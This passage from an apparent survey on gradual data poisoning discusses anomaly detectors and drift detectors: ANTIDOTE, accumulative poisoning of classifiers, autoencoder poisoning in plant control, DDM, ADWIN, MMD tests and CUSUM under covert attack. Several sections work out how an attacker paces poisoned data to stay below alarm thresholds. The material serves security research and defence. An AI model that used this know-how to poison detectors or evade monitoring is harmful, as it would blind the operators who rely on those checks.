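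MAD = 1.486 × median of |r<sub>i</sub> − median(r)|,

where the r<sub>i</sub> are the readings projected onto a direction. The factor 1.486 makes the MAD agree with the standard deviation on normally distributed data.

For the five values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 1.58 and the MAD is 1.49. If an attacker changes the last value to 20, the standard deviation rises to 9.2 and the MAD stays at 1.49. Chaff that occasionally makes a route's volume very large therefore has little influence on the directions ANTIDOTE picks.

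No quick method finds the exact direction with the largest MAD, so ANTIDOTE uses an existing approximation called PCA-GRID. PCA-GRID starts from a candidate direction, tries a grid of angles between it and each axis in turn, and keeps the best. After several rounds with progressively narrower grids, it removes that direction from the data and searches for the next. ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a robust alternative to the mean, the point with the smallest total distance to all readings.

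The alarm threshold also had to change. The original threshold assumes normally distributed residuals, but the real residuals had heavier tails. With PCA-GRID, it greatly underestimated their spread and, as Nelson notes, would have raised too many alarms on normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median and the MAD to fit a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and sets the threshold at a high quantile.

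PCA and ANTIDOTE perform about equally well on clean traffic. In Nelson's comparison, 10% chaff makes the trade-off between detections and false alarms much worse for PCA but only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE. Rubinstein and colleagues found that ANTIDOTE rejects more of the contaminated training data and protects almost all flows, and that its advantage grows with the amount of poison. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also reports that ANTIDOTE keeps a significantly lower false positive rate under poisoning.

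PCA had weak spots even without poisoning. Over 24 weeks of data, Nelson found that the flows between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently left little residual, so a flood there had a good chance of going undetected. ANTIDOTE removed that weakness, but a flow at the Washington site remained moderately exposed under both methods.

A robust statistic reduces the effect of each false reading, so the attacker has to add more volume and has more data rejected. But an attacker who controls half of the readings can move a median, and therefore the MAD, as far as they like. The locally informed attacker adds chaff whenever the entry link is busier than average, which may be nearly half the time. Most of those additions are small, which probably explains why ANTIDOTE resists this attack. The statistic would offer the least protection against a slow attacker who raises the volume in most time slots.

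### A quiet preparation and one trigger batch

The chaff attacker does visible damage a little at a time. An attacker can also use the slow phase to make changes that do no visible harm, then cause all the damage in one step. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tests this on image classifiers that learn from a stream of batches. The classifiers aren't detectors, and the attack aims to ruin their accuracy rather than hide one input, but the experiments measure how much the preparation helps the attacker.

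Each training step moves the model's parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and its gradient is the direction in which it rises fastest. To a first approximation, a step on the trigger batch changes the loss on fresh test data by

−β · ∇L(test data) · ∇L(trigger batch),

where β is the step size and the two gradients ∇L form a dot product. Normally both gradients point roughly the same way, so the product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker wants to bring the model to a place where they point in opposite directions, so that an ordinary training step on the trigger raises the loss.

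During the preparation, the attacker alters each batch so that part of its gradient agrees with the gradient of the unaltered batch, which keeps accuracy up. The other part lowers the dot product, which makes the model more sensitive to the trigger. In the tests on streamed images, the attacker stopped if accuracy fell below a floor such as 80%. The changes to individual images were too small for a person to notice easily.

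Pang and colleagues trained a network for 40 passes through clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. In the online setting, the attacker then altered images in the incoming stream. In the federated setting, many devices compute model updates on their own data, and a server adds up the updates. The attacker altered these updates directly. "Clipped" in the table means the server capped the size of each update at 10.

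| Setting | Preparation | Trigger | Accuracy before trigger | Accuracy after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | none | clean | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Online | yes | clean | 80.9% | 76.9% |
| Online | none | poisoned | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Online | yes | poisoned | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| Federated, clipped | none | poisoned | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Federated, clipped | yes | clean | 82.1% | 27.7% |
| Federated, unclipped | none | poisoned, scaled up 50 times | 83.4% | 10.2% |

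In the clipped federated test, preparation increased the accuracy loss from 11 points to 54, even though the trigger was clean. An operator monitoring accuracy would have seen it fall by little more than a point over 1,000 training steps and then collapse in a single step. The online attack was much weaker, and preparation increased the damage done by a poisoned trigger from 2.5 points to about 9.

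In the last row, which has no cap, one sufficiently exaggerated update reduced the model's accuracy to that of guessing among ten classes, without any preparation. Preparation helps the attacker because clipping makes single large updates ineffective. With a tighter cap of 1, unprepared triggers never lowered accuracy below 83%, but prepared attacks lowered it to as little as 62%. A tight cap also slows honest learning.

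The preparation has to last long enough for the trigger to do much damage. In one series with clean triggers, accuracy after the trigger was still 84% with 50 preparatory steps but 42% with 500. With a poisoned trigger, accuracy fell to 34% after only 200 steps. An attacker who is willing to prepare for longer can therefore make the final batch less suspicious.

The attack sounds small if one counts the share of all data. Pang and colleagues calculate it as

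share of each batch × preparatory passes / (clean passes + preparatory passes) = 100% × 2 / (40 + 2) ≈ 4.76%.

The attacker altered every image in every batch for two full passes through the data. Altered images make up less than 5% of the total only because 40 clean passes came first. After 98 clean passes, the same attack would have made up 2%. The total also counts each clean image 40 times. If each distinct image were counted once, there would be at least as many altered versions as clean originals.

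For an attacker who can't take over whole batches, what matters most is how much of each batch the attack requires. With 10% of the images in each online batch, or roughly 0.5% of all the data, the model still lost 6.2 points in the final step under the full version of the attack, about half the 12 points it lost at 100%.

The attacker needs the model's current parameters at every step and a sample of test data, and has to choose the trigger batch in advance. In the federated tests, an attacker who controls only some of the devices also has to know what the honest devices are sending to cancel it out. Some of the larger online drops, of up to 12 points, came from runs in which the team also raised the training algorithm's momentum setting during the preparation, which someone who supplies only data can't normally do.

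The altered preparatory images were less anomalous under four detection methods than images from a direct poisoning attack. The final collapse, however, is very easy to notice. Operators who kept a copy of the earlier model can restore it, although a copy made during the preparation would still be sensitive to the trigger.

### When the steps don't add up

An attacker with plenty of time and knowledge can still fail. Unlike the attacks on the traffic monitor and the image classifier, the attacks on industrial control systems in Kravchik and Shabtai's *Can't Boil This Frog* mostly failed, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, its training data and its retraining schedule.

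The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. After training on normal sensor readings, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alert. The attacker controls a sensor and plans to send a specific false reading, such as that a tank is nearly empty when it is full, so that the plant keeps filling it until it overflows. Before the attack, the attacker has to send other false readings that gradually train the autoencoder to reconstruct the planned one accurately.

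Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms for gradual poisoning. One interpolates, using readings between normal behaviour and the planned attack. The other, back-gradient optimisation, runs training backwards to calculate how each false sample affected the final model, then improves the sample. In both cases, an intermediate sample reaches the training data only if it passes the current detector.

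The algorithms could hide only a small set of attack types and magnitudes. On SWaT, a set of recordings from a water treatment testbed, the autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai conclude that neural detectors of physical processes are harder to poison than those for malware or images.

Falsifying sensor readings by a larger amount requires either bigger steps, which raise alerts, or more steps. After each retraining, the detector must still accept normal readings, or its false alarms will reveal the attack. If a detector models normal data as a sphere, the sphere's centre can move in any direction without this conflict. An autoencoder, however, has to learn that a full tank and one falsely reported as empty are both normal, although the plant's other sensors give the same readings in both cases. There may be no sequence of small, acceptable changes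 that leads to the target.

Precise poisoning is also harder because the detector processes overlapping sequences of readings over time, so one false reading appears in many sequences. The detector tries to reconstruct that reading in some sequences and uses it to reconstruct other readings in others. A change that helps the attacker in one sequence may therefore increase the error in the next.

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. They tested the same two algorithms on more real-world data and against detectors with different settings and designs, and they present the algorithms as effective. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis, since some attacks in the earlier study also succeeded, but the later one is harder to read as evidence that industrial detectors are safe. It also proposes countermeasures.

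The extended study also moved from recordings to a running simulation of a chemical plant, known as the Tennessee Eastman process. A false reading in a recording changes nothing else, but in a running plant the controller receives the same false value as the detector and acts on it. If a sensor reports too little water, the controller may open a valve, which then changes the readings of other sensors. These reactions can make the poison easier to detect and less effective. A slow attack on a live plant disturbs the process every time the attacker injects false readings, a drawback that doesn't appear in tests on recorded data.

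An attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule mainly loses time. Kravchik and colleagues suggest that the attacker estimate the longest plausible interval between retrainings and wait at least that long between injections, so that the detector has learned one step before the next begins. If the operators retrain weekly but the attacker has to allow for monthly retraining, a twelve-step attack takes a year instead of twelve weeks.

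### When a single injection is the better choice

One-shot poisoning is the obvious choice where nothing checks the size of an injection. The unclipped federated model failed after a single exaggerated update, and a new detector may have no reference to compare its first training batch with. A fixed reference can also favour a fast attack, because if every batch has to pass the same test, waiting doesn't widen what the filter accepts.

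A single large injection is also the better choice when the target is close. If the detector refits its centre from scratch on each batch, an attacker who controls a share ν of every batch moves the centre by ν radii in the first batch and never by more than ν/(1 − ν) radii in total. Kloft and Laskov's most distant web exploit lay at 0.179 radii, so hiding it with one injection takes 17.9% of a single batch. A gradual attack needs only 15.3% of each batch, but it needs three batches in a row, so it uses more than two and a half times as many points.

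A distant target, however, favours the gradual attack. With a growing memory, one retraining can't move the centre by a full radius, so an attacker who needs to move it further has to spread the attack over several retrainings. The fast attacker also has to know which batch the operators will train on. If they keep only the latest week, as the traffic monitor does, chaff sent a week too early is no longer in the training data when the flood begins.

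Limited access also favours a fast attack. Someone who has broken into a router may lose access at any moment, and each additional week gives the operators more data to find a trend in. On the traffic monitor, spreading the attack over three weeks lowered the extra traffic in the busiest week by about two percentage points but raised the total extra traffic by 13% of a normal week's volume. The gradual attack makes sense only if a single 18% jump would be likely to trigger an investigation and three smaller rises would not.

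Whether a single large injection is enough also depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to get a flood past the monitor needs the poisoned model to stay in service until the flood arrives, so the injection fails if it makes the operators restore last week's model. An attacker who only wants to disable a classifier can accept being noticed a minute later.

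## What drift detectors compare and which gradual changes they miss

To notice slow changes, operators can run a drift detector on the model's errors or on the data. According to *Learning under Concept Drift*, the detector measures how much the new errors or data differ from the old, then tests whether chance could explain the difference. Both kinds of detector can miss a gradual attack, but for different reasons.

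### Watching the model's errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in 2004 in *Learning with Drift Detection*, assumes that a model's error rate falls or stays level as long as the data don't change. After each prediction, DDM needs the true label. After i examples, it calculates the share of wrong predictions, p<sub>i</sub>, and the standard deviation of that share,

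s<sub>i</sub> = √(p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)/i).

It stores p<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>min</sub>, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> reaches p<sub>min</sub> + 2s<sub>min</sub> and signals drift at p<sub>min</sub> + 3s<sub>min</sub>. A new model then trains on only the examples that arrived since the warning.

Suppose a model has been wrong on 10% of 1,000 examples, and its error rate suddenly doubles. DDM gives a warning about 106 examples after the change and signals drift after about 240. If the model had seen 100,000 examples before the change, the drift signal would take about 1,940, because the new errors have to raise an average over many more examples. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes this loss of sensitivity over long periods. RDDM, a later version of DDM, reduces the problem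 by discarding old examples.

The long memory helps DDM detect slow changes. Suppose that after those 100,000 examples the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per 1,000 examples. DDM signals drift after about 22,000 more examples, when the error rate is 12.2%, because p<sub>min</sub> remains a fixed reference. But operators who refit the model every 10,000 examples may reset DDM each time, since the stored minimum was measured on the old model. With those resets, the same slow rise wouldn't normally trigger even a warning.

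The original tests of DDM give less information about slow changes than about sudden ones. On one dataset with a sudden change, DDM reduced a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. On the only dataset that Gama and colleagues label as gradual, it reduced the network's error rate from 23.3% to 22.5%, although it nearly halved a decision tree's error rate. DDM raised no alarm on census data collected at a single point in time, where the team expected no drift.

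The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) aims to catch gradual changes sooner by measuring the number of examples between one error and the next. Let d be the average distance and s its standard deviation. EDDM stores their values from when d + 2s was highest, and calculates

(d + 2s) / (d<sub>max</sub> + 2s<sub>max</sub>).

A ratio below 0.95 gives a warning, and one below 0.90 signals drift. If errors occur at random at a rate of 10%, they are 10 examples apart on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A rise in the error rate to about 11.1% would bring the ratio below 0.90. But after 30 errors, the average distance still has a standard error of 17%, so chance alone can easily cause an alarm. This fits the finding in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* that EDDM is sensitive to noise and prone to false positives.

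The Page-Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, adds up how far recent accuracy has departed from its earlier average and signals drift when the sum rises too far above its minimum.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own time scale. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) presented it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* so that users wouldn't have to guess how fast the data change. When it monitors errors, it keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. It tries many ways of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ results and a newer part of n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

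√[½(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ)],

where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ sets the tolerated risk of a false alarm, ADWIN signals drift and drops the older part. While no cut exceeds the threshold, the window keeps growing. If the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per 1,000 examples from the start of the window, and δ is 0.002, the two halves differ enough after about 53,000 examples. By then the error rate has risen by 5.3 points.

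### When the labels are missing or false

All these calculations need true labels, which the backbone monitor doesn't have. Operators may instead assume that whatever the model accepted is normal. If the labels come from the model being tested, its predictions always match them and the measured error is zero, however far an attacker has moved the model. Labels from last week's model are only slightly better, because the measured error is then the disagreement between two successive versions, which stays small in a frog-boiling attack.

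An attacker who can change labels can also influence when the detector raises an alarm. If a two-class model makes 10% errors and the attacker flips 5% of the labels at random, the measured error rate rises to 14%, although the model is no worse. If this triggers DDM, the new model trains on just the examples since the warning, about 130 in the earlier example. Thirty mislabeled examples among them would be 2.4% of everything DDM had processed but over a fifth of the new training set. Once a model has learned the false labels, its measured error can fall again, so a low error rate doesn't show that the model is sound.

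Even with true labels, an attack may leave the overall error rate almost unchanged. If one kind of exploit makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, a model that starts missing all of them raises its error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. After 100,000 examples at 10% error, DDM signals drift only if its running average error rate rises by about 0.19 points. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which the data near the decision boundary change but the error rate doesn't, and proposes monitoring the model's uncertainty instead. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* argues more broadly that a model's loss can't reveal drift in general, because how they are related depends on the type of model and the setting.

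In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested how EDDM responds to poisoned labels. They used IoTID20, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, and five classifiers that learn continuously from a stream. They gave false labels to a randomly chosen share of the training examples and ran EDDM on the classifiers' output. The table gives the number of EDDM alarms for the classifiers without a defence.

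| Classifier | No labels flipped | 40% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Streaming random patches | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 |

Three classifiers produced 13 EDDM alarms without any poisoning, and one of them produced only 3 when 40% of the labels were flipped. None of the alarms in the label-flip tests coincided with a poisoned sample. When noise was added to the inputs instead, at most one alarm per run coincided with a poisoned sample, even in a run with 24 alarms. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that an EDDM alarm is not proof of poisoning.

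The alarm counts support that conclusion, but the lack of overlap is harder to interpret. With 100% of the labels flipped, every training sample was poisoned, so any alarm on the training stream would have coincided with a poisoned sample. With 40% flipped, about 6 of the 15 alarms for leveraging bagging should have coincided with poisoned samples by chance. The alarms and the poisoned samples therefore probably came from different parts of the data, such as a test set and a training set. If so, the overlap doesn't measure whether EDDM reacts to poisoning. Even on a single stream, an error-based detector would usually react only after the model had learned from the false labels and begun to make mistakes.

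Without poisoning, the three classifiers with 13 alarms had an accuracy of 94.2% and a precision of 88.8%, the same scores a classifier would get by assigning every sample to a class that makes up 94.2% of the data. Their alarms may only mark places where the rarer class became more common. The study also held the poisoning rate constant within each run, so it didn't test a frog-boiling attack. Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and significance tests to future work.

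### Comparing the data themselves

Many drift detectors compare the inputs in two windows of time and need no labels. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one variable at a time. For each value x, it calculates the share of readings at or below x in each window, F₁(x) and F₂(x). Its statistic is the largest gap between the two,

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

With 1,000 independent readings in each window and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test signals a difference when D exceeds about 0.061. If the readings follow a normal distribution, shifting the mean by about 0.15 standard deviations makes D that large. *Detecting Concept Drift in the Presence of Sparsity* (2022) describes a streaming version called KSWIN, which keeps the last n readings and compares the newest r with the other n − r.

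Testing each variable separately misses changes in how variables relate. Suppose the traffic volumes on two backbone links used to vary independently and now rise and fall together. If each link's distribution is unchanged, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test will detect no change on either link.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables together. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that is large when two readings are similar and small when they are not. In squared form,

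MMD² = average k within window 1 + average k within window 2 − 2 × average k between the windows.

If both windows come from the same distribution, readings are about as similar across the windows as within them, and the MMD is near zero. A permutation test shows how large an MMD chance can produce. It pools the readings, splits them at random into two new windows and recalculates the MMD, repeating this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen threshold.

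False labels don't affect a test that uses only inputs, but the test can't detect them either. If an attacker flips labels and leaves the inputs alone, both windows look the same to the test. Operators can compare labels too, if they have them. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* adds that tests on the data may need many samples and tend to raise more false alarms, although they can detect changes that haven't yet affected the model's accuracy.

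False inputs are a problem if they enter the reference data, as last week's false inputs do when the reference window moves forward. Korycki and Krawczyk object more generally that existing drift detectors measure how much two sets of data differ without examining what the new data contain. They propose using a trained neural network, a Boltzmann machine, instead.

### A drift of 0.01 standard deviations per batch

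How much a test on the data can detect depends heavily on which earlier data it uses as a reference. In an invented example, each batch contains 1,000 independent readings with a standard deviation of 1. Batch 0 has a mean of 0, and an attacker raises the mean by another 0.01 with each later batch.

The difference between two batch averages has a standard error of √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.0447. For neighbouring batches, the expected difference is therefore

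z = 0.01 / 0.0447 = 0.22

standard errors. A test that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm will signal a difference 5.6% of the time, so it is hardly better than raising alarms at random. By batch 40, however, the mean has moved by 0.40, and the comparison with batch 0 gives

z = 0.40 / 0.0447 = 8.9.

A difference that large almost never occurs by chance. The table compares four choices of reference, with an alarm threshold of z = 3. The last row assumes that the mean was stable for at least ten batches before the attack.

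| New data | Reference | Expected z at batch 40 | First batch with expected z above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch | Previous batch (sliding) | 0.22 | never |
| Latest batch | All earlier batches from batch 0 (growing) | 6.4 | 19 |
| Latest batch | Batch 0 (fixed) | 8.9 | 14 |
| Latest ten batches | Ten batches before those (sliding) | 7.1 | 9 |

A sliding reference can work if its windows are long enough, as the last row shows. With L batches in each window, the difference between the two averages is L times as large and the standard error is smaller by a factor of √L, so z grows as L<sup>1.5</sup>. Windows of six batches are enough to exceed z = 3. If the attacker moves ten times more slowly, the operators need windows of 27 batches. They can always detect a steady trend by making the windows longer, but an attacker who knows the window length can choose a speed that stays below the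 threshold.

These comparisons are less clear in real traffic. Neighbouring five-minute readings tend to be similar, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent readings, and the true z is lower. A fixed reference may also be unusual, for example because it comes from a holiday week.

Comparison with the fixed reference would also give z = 8.9 if customers' growing use of video had moved the mean by 0.40. If the operators decide that the change is natural, they will probably replace the reference with recent data to stop the alarms. If they are wrong, the new reference will include the shift the attacker has already caused, and the next 0.40 will have to build up from zero before the test detects it.

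### Drift that even unlimited data don't reveal

In the example, comparing neighbouring batches fails because each batch has too few readings. With a million readings per batch instead of 1,000, the same difference of 0.01 would give a z of about 7. Some other changes stay hidden however many readings there are, because of the windows the detector compares. Hinder and colleagues worked out exactly which changes these are.

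They consider an ideal detector with so many readings that sampling error disappears. It raises an alarm whenever the average distributions in two compared windows differ at all. Choose any set S of possible readings, such as volumes above 130, and let f(t) be the probability that a reading at time t falls in S. If readings arrive at a constant rate, the average of f over a window W of length |W| is

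(1/|W|) ∫<sub>W</sub> f(t) dt.

They prove that the detector misses the drift if and only if, for every possible S, this average is the same in both windows of every pair it compares. The result holds for any measure of difference that is zero only for identical distributions. A detector catches every drift exactly when the condition holds only for constant f.

The consequences differ between the usual references:

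- With two neighbouring sliding windows of length l, the hidden changes are those that repeat every l. Each window then contains one full cycle, wherever it starts.
- With a fixed reference and a sliding window of length l for new data, the hidden changes also repeat every l after the reference period ends. In addition, their average over a cycle must equal the average in the reference.
- With a growing reference, the distribution can change in any way before the comparisons begin, but from then on it must stay constant at its earlier average. No continuing change stays hidden.

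A steady trend satisfies none of these conditions. If f rises by b per unit of time, its averages over two neighbouring windows of length l differ by bl, so the ideal detector would notice any b above zero. For periodic drift, the difference is exactly zero, so more data don't help and the operators have to compare different windows.

Hinder and colleagues checked the theorem with simulated streams of 1,000 samples that switched between two distributions. The windows for new data held 100 samples, and the initial reference windows held 100 or 150. They ran an MMD permutation test with 2,500 shuffles at each comparison and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. The table gives the 10th to 90th percentile range of these p-values over 500 runs. A value of 0.00 means the test clearly detected the drift.

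| Stream | Fixed reference, 100 samples | Fixed reference, 150 samples | Growing reference, initially 100 | Sliding reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Changes at random for 100 samples, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 |
| Changes at random for 100 samples, then periodic | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In these streams, the test missed the drift exactly where the theorem predicts. It missed the drift in the periodic stream when the fixed reference held 100 samples but detected it when the reference held 150, because 150 samples don't make up a whole number of cycles. Hinder and colleagues report one exception to the predictions in the full set of tests, and they caution that such hidden drifts may be numerically unstable.

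These hidden periodic changes are of limited use for gradual poisoning. If operators retrain on complete windows of length l, a stream that repeats every l gives them the same mix of training data each time, so the model doesn't change. If the detector also uses a clean fixed reference, the average over each later cycle has to match the clean data, so an attacker could change when familiar readings arrive but couldn't add a new kind of reading. Periodic changes are more useful for hiding something that happens regularly, such as a burst of unwanted traffic every night, if it was already happening when monitoring began.

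Detectors that compare only whole batches make it easier for an attacker to avoid detection. Hinder and colleagues note that these detectors can miss any drift within a batch if the averages of the batches agree. On the backbone, an attacker could send all of one week's chaff on Monday and all of the next week's on Friday without changing the weekly distribution of volumes.

Operators can catch some of these changes by running several detectors, because a change then goes undetected only if every detector misses it. In the ideal case, a growing reference combined with a pair of sliding windows detects all periodic drift. A pair of 7-day sliding windows combined with a pair of 6½-day windows still misses changes that repeat every half day, because both lengths are multiples of half a day.

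The same property can help a detector ignore expected changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in pressure readings from a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. Their method mainly flagged weekends when it used one-day sliding windows, but mainly flagged the leak when it used one-week windows. They also tried windows of 6½ days to check that the improvement came from matching the weekly cycle and not just from using longer windows. With one-week windows, however, a manipulation that repeats every week produces a difference only while it is starting. If an attacker introduces it slowly enough, each week will again differ too little from the last for the test to detect.

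## How attack speed affects the time to detection

A test that compares two windows of data detects a slow change only if the windows are long enough, so operators must guess the attack's speed when they set the window length. CUSUM (cumulative sum) needs no window. It adds up the evidence of change from each reading and raises an alarm when the total is too large to attribute to chance. Operators must still choose what size of change to look for and how many false alarms to tolerate, and an attacker who knows those choices can pick a speed that is harder to detect.

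### Adding up the evidence

For each reading x, CUSUM calculates the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(x) = log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)],

where f₀ is the probability density of normal readings and f₁ the density expected after the change. The ratio is positive if x is likelier after the change than before it. CUSUM then updates a running sum,

W<sub>n</sub> = max(0, W<sub>n−1</sub> + ℓ(x<sub>n</sub>)),

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't build up a negative balance that an attack would first have to cancel.

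Suppose normal readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the detector looks for a rise in the mean to μ. Each reading x then adds ℓ(x) = μ(x − μ/2) to a running sum, which is set to 0 whenever it would go negative. With μ = 1, the readings 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and −0.3 contribute −0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.8, so the sum goes 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5. The average contribution is −μ²/2 before the change, which keeps the sum near zero, and +μ²/2 afterwards.

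*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows a run in which the mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 readings, a change too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker but would have caused a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay was shorter than usual. By the formulas below, a threshold of 2 gives an average delay of about 230 readings and a false alarm about every 880.

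The older Shewhart chart compares only the current reading or batch with a threshold, without using earlier ones. A per-batch test with a fixed reference works the same way. Suppose a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM chart each raise a false alarm once in 10,000 readings on average, and the mean shifts by 0.1. The Shewhart chart then takes about 6,800 single readings to detect the shift, while CUSUM takes about 605.

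### Delay and false alarms

The detection delay is the average time from the start of a change to the alarm, and the time to false alarm is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed. Operators usually start with the time to false alarm. As *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) describes the procedure, they choose the shortest time to false alarm they can tolerate, written γ, set the threshold to match, and then check the resulting detection delay.

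γ is only an average. The time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed for high thresholds, a result that *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* applies to CUSUM. With γ = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 readings is therefore already about 10%.

Raising the threshold is cheap if the change is large. The delay grows in proportion to the threshold while the time to false alarm grows exponentially with it, as *Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection for Seismic Tremors* (2019) notes for CUSUM and a variant of it. The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of γ. Gary Lorden proved the exact form in 1971. For a fixed change and a large γ, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

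log γ / D(f₁‖f₀).

This is a worst-case delay, in which the sum is at zero when the change begins. The sum has to climb to about log γ, and it rises by an average of D per reading. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ℓ(x) over readings from the new distribution. It measures the average evidence of the change in one reading, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

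For a shift of μ standard deviations in the mean of normally distributed readings, D = μ²/2, so halving the shift cuts the evidence per reading to a quarter. With μ = 1 and γ = 10,000, Lorden's formula gives 9.2/0.5, or about 18 readings. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five readings.

### An attacker who knows γ

Lorden's result assumes that the change stays fixed as γ grows. An attacker who knows γ can choose a smaller shift when the operators tolerate fewer false alarms. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) worked out what this attacker can gain in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. They replace separate readings with a continuous noise signal (Brownian motion), to which the attack adds a constant drift μ. One unit of time corresponds roughly to one reading with a standard deviation of 1.

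In this model, known formulas give both averages exactly:

γ = (2/μ²)(e<sup>h</sup> − h − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(e<sup>−h</sup> + h − 1)

The first formula determines h from γ and μ, and the second then gives the delay. Ramtin and colleagues define the damage as μ × delay, the total shift the attacker adds before the alarm. The table applies the formulas to γ = 10,000, which is about five weeks of five-minute readings on the backbone.

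| Shift μ | Threshold h | Delay by Lorden's formula | Exact delay | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 1,840 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.033 | 2.2 | 16,900 | 2,330 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 184,000 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 18,400,000 | 9,370 | 9 |

Lorden's formula is close to the exact delay for a shift of 1, but for a shift of 0.001 it gives a delay of millions of readings, which is far too long. A detector that raises a false alarm every γ = 10,000 readings on average won't take that long to raise an alarm under attack, so the exact delay levels off just below γ as the shift shrinks.

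Ramtin and colleagues distinguish three regimes, depending on what happens to γμ² as γ grows:

- If γμ² grows without limit, the delay is about (2/μ²) log(γμ²). It becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of γ, so the detector still works.
- If γμ² approaches a constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ. For μ = 1/√γ the fraction is 56%.
- If γμ² shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ, and alarms come hardly any sooner than they would without an attack.

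An attacker is called covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to γ, which happens when the shift μ is of order 1/√γ or smaller. The attacker does the most damage, of order √γ, when μ is of order 1/√γ. Because the delay can't exceed γ, reducing μ further gains almost no extra time, and the damage falls in proportion to μ. In the table, reducing μ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the attack last 1.7 times as long and cuts the damage to a sixth.

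Solving the formulas for the attacker's best shift gives μ ≈ 3.3/√γ and a damage of about 0.77√γ. If operators make false alarms a hundred times rarer, a patient attacker can therefore do ten times as much damage. With a fixed shift of 1, the same change would increase the damage only from about 15 to 24.

A "covert" attack may still be detectable later, because the analysis stops at the first alarm. A shift of 0.01 nearly doubles the alarm rate. After a year of the attack, the average of about 105,000 readings will be more than three standard errors above the old mean, which operators can detect if they know the old mean that precisely.

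The conclusion also depends on the definition of damage. On the backbone, μ × delay could represent the total volume of chaff sent before the alarm, but it doesn't measure how far the model moves. If the operators refit the model from scratch every week, a constant shift of μ moves its centre by at most μ, however long the attack lasts. And if harm grows with the square of the shift, as squared prediction errors do, slower attacks do less harm before the alarm: 15, 6, 0.6 and 0.01 for shifts of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

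### Separate readings and other kinds of change

Real monitors record separate readings, so the sum usually jumps a little past the threshold instead of landing on it. This overshoot generally makes exact formulas impossible. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that the overshoot disappears as the attack distribution approaches the no-attack distribution, under conditions it verifies for Gaussian and exponential distributions. The continuous-time formulas then hold in the limit, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence in place of μ²/2.

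The discrete version therefore also covers an attacker who changes the spread. If the variance rises from 1 to 1 + σ² and the mean rises by μ, the divergence for small changes is approximately

μ²/2 + σ⁴/4.

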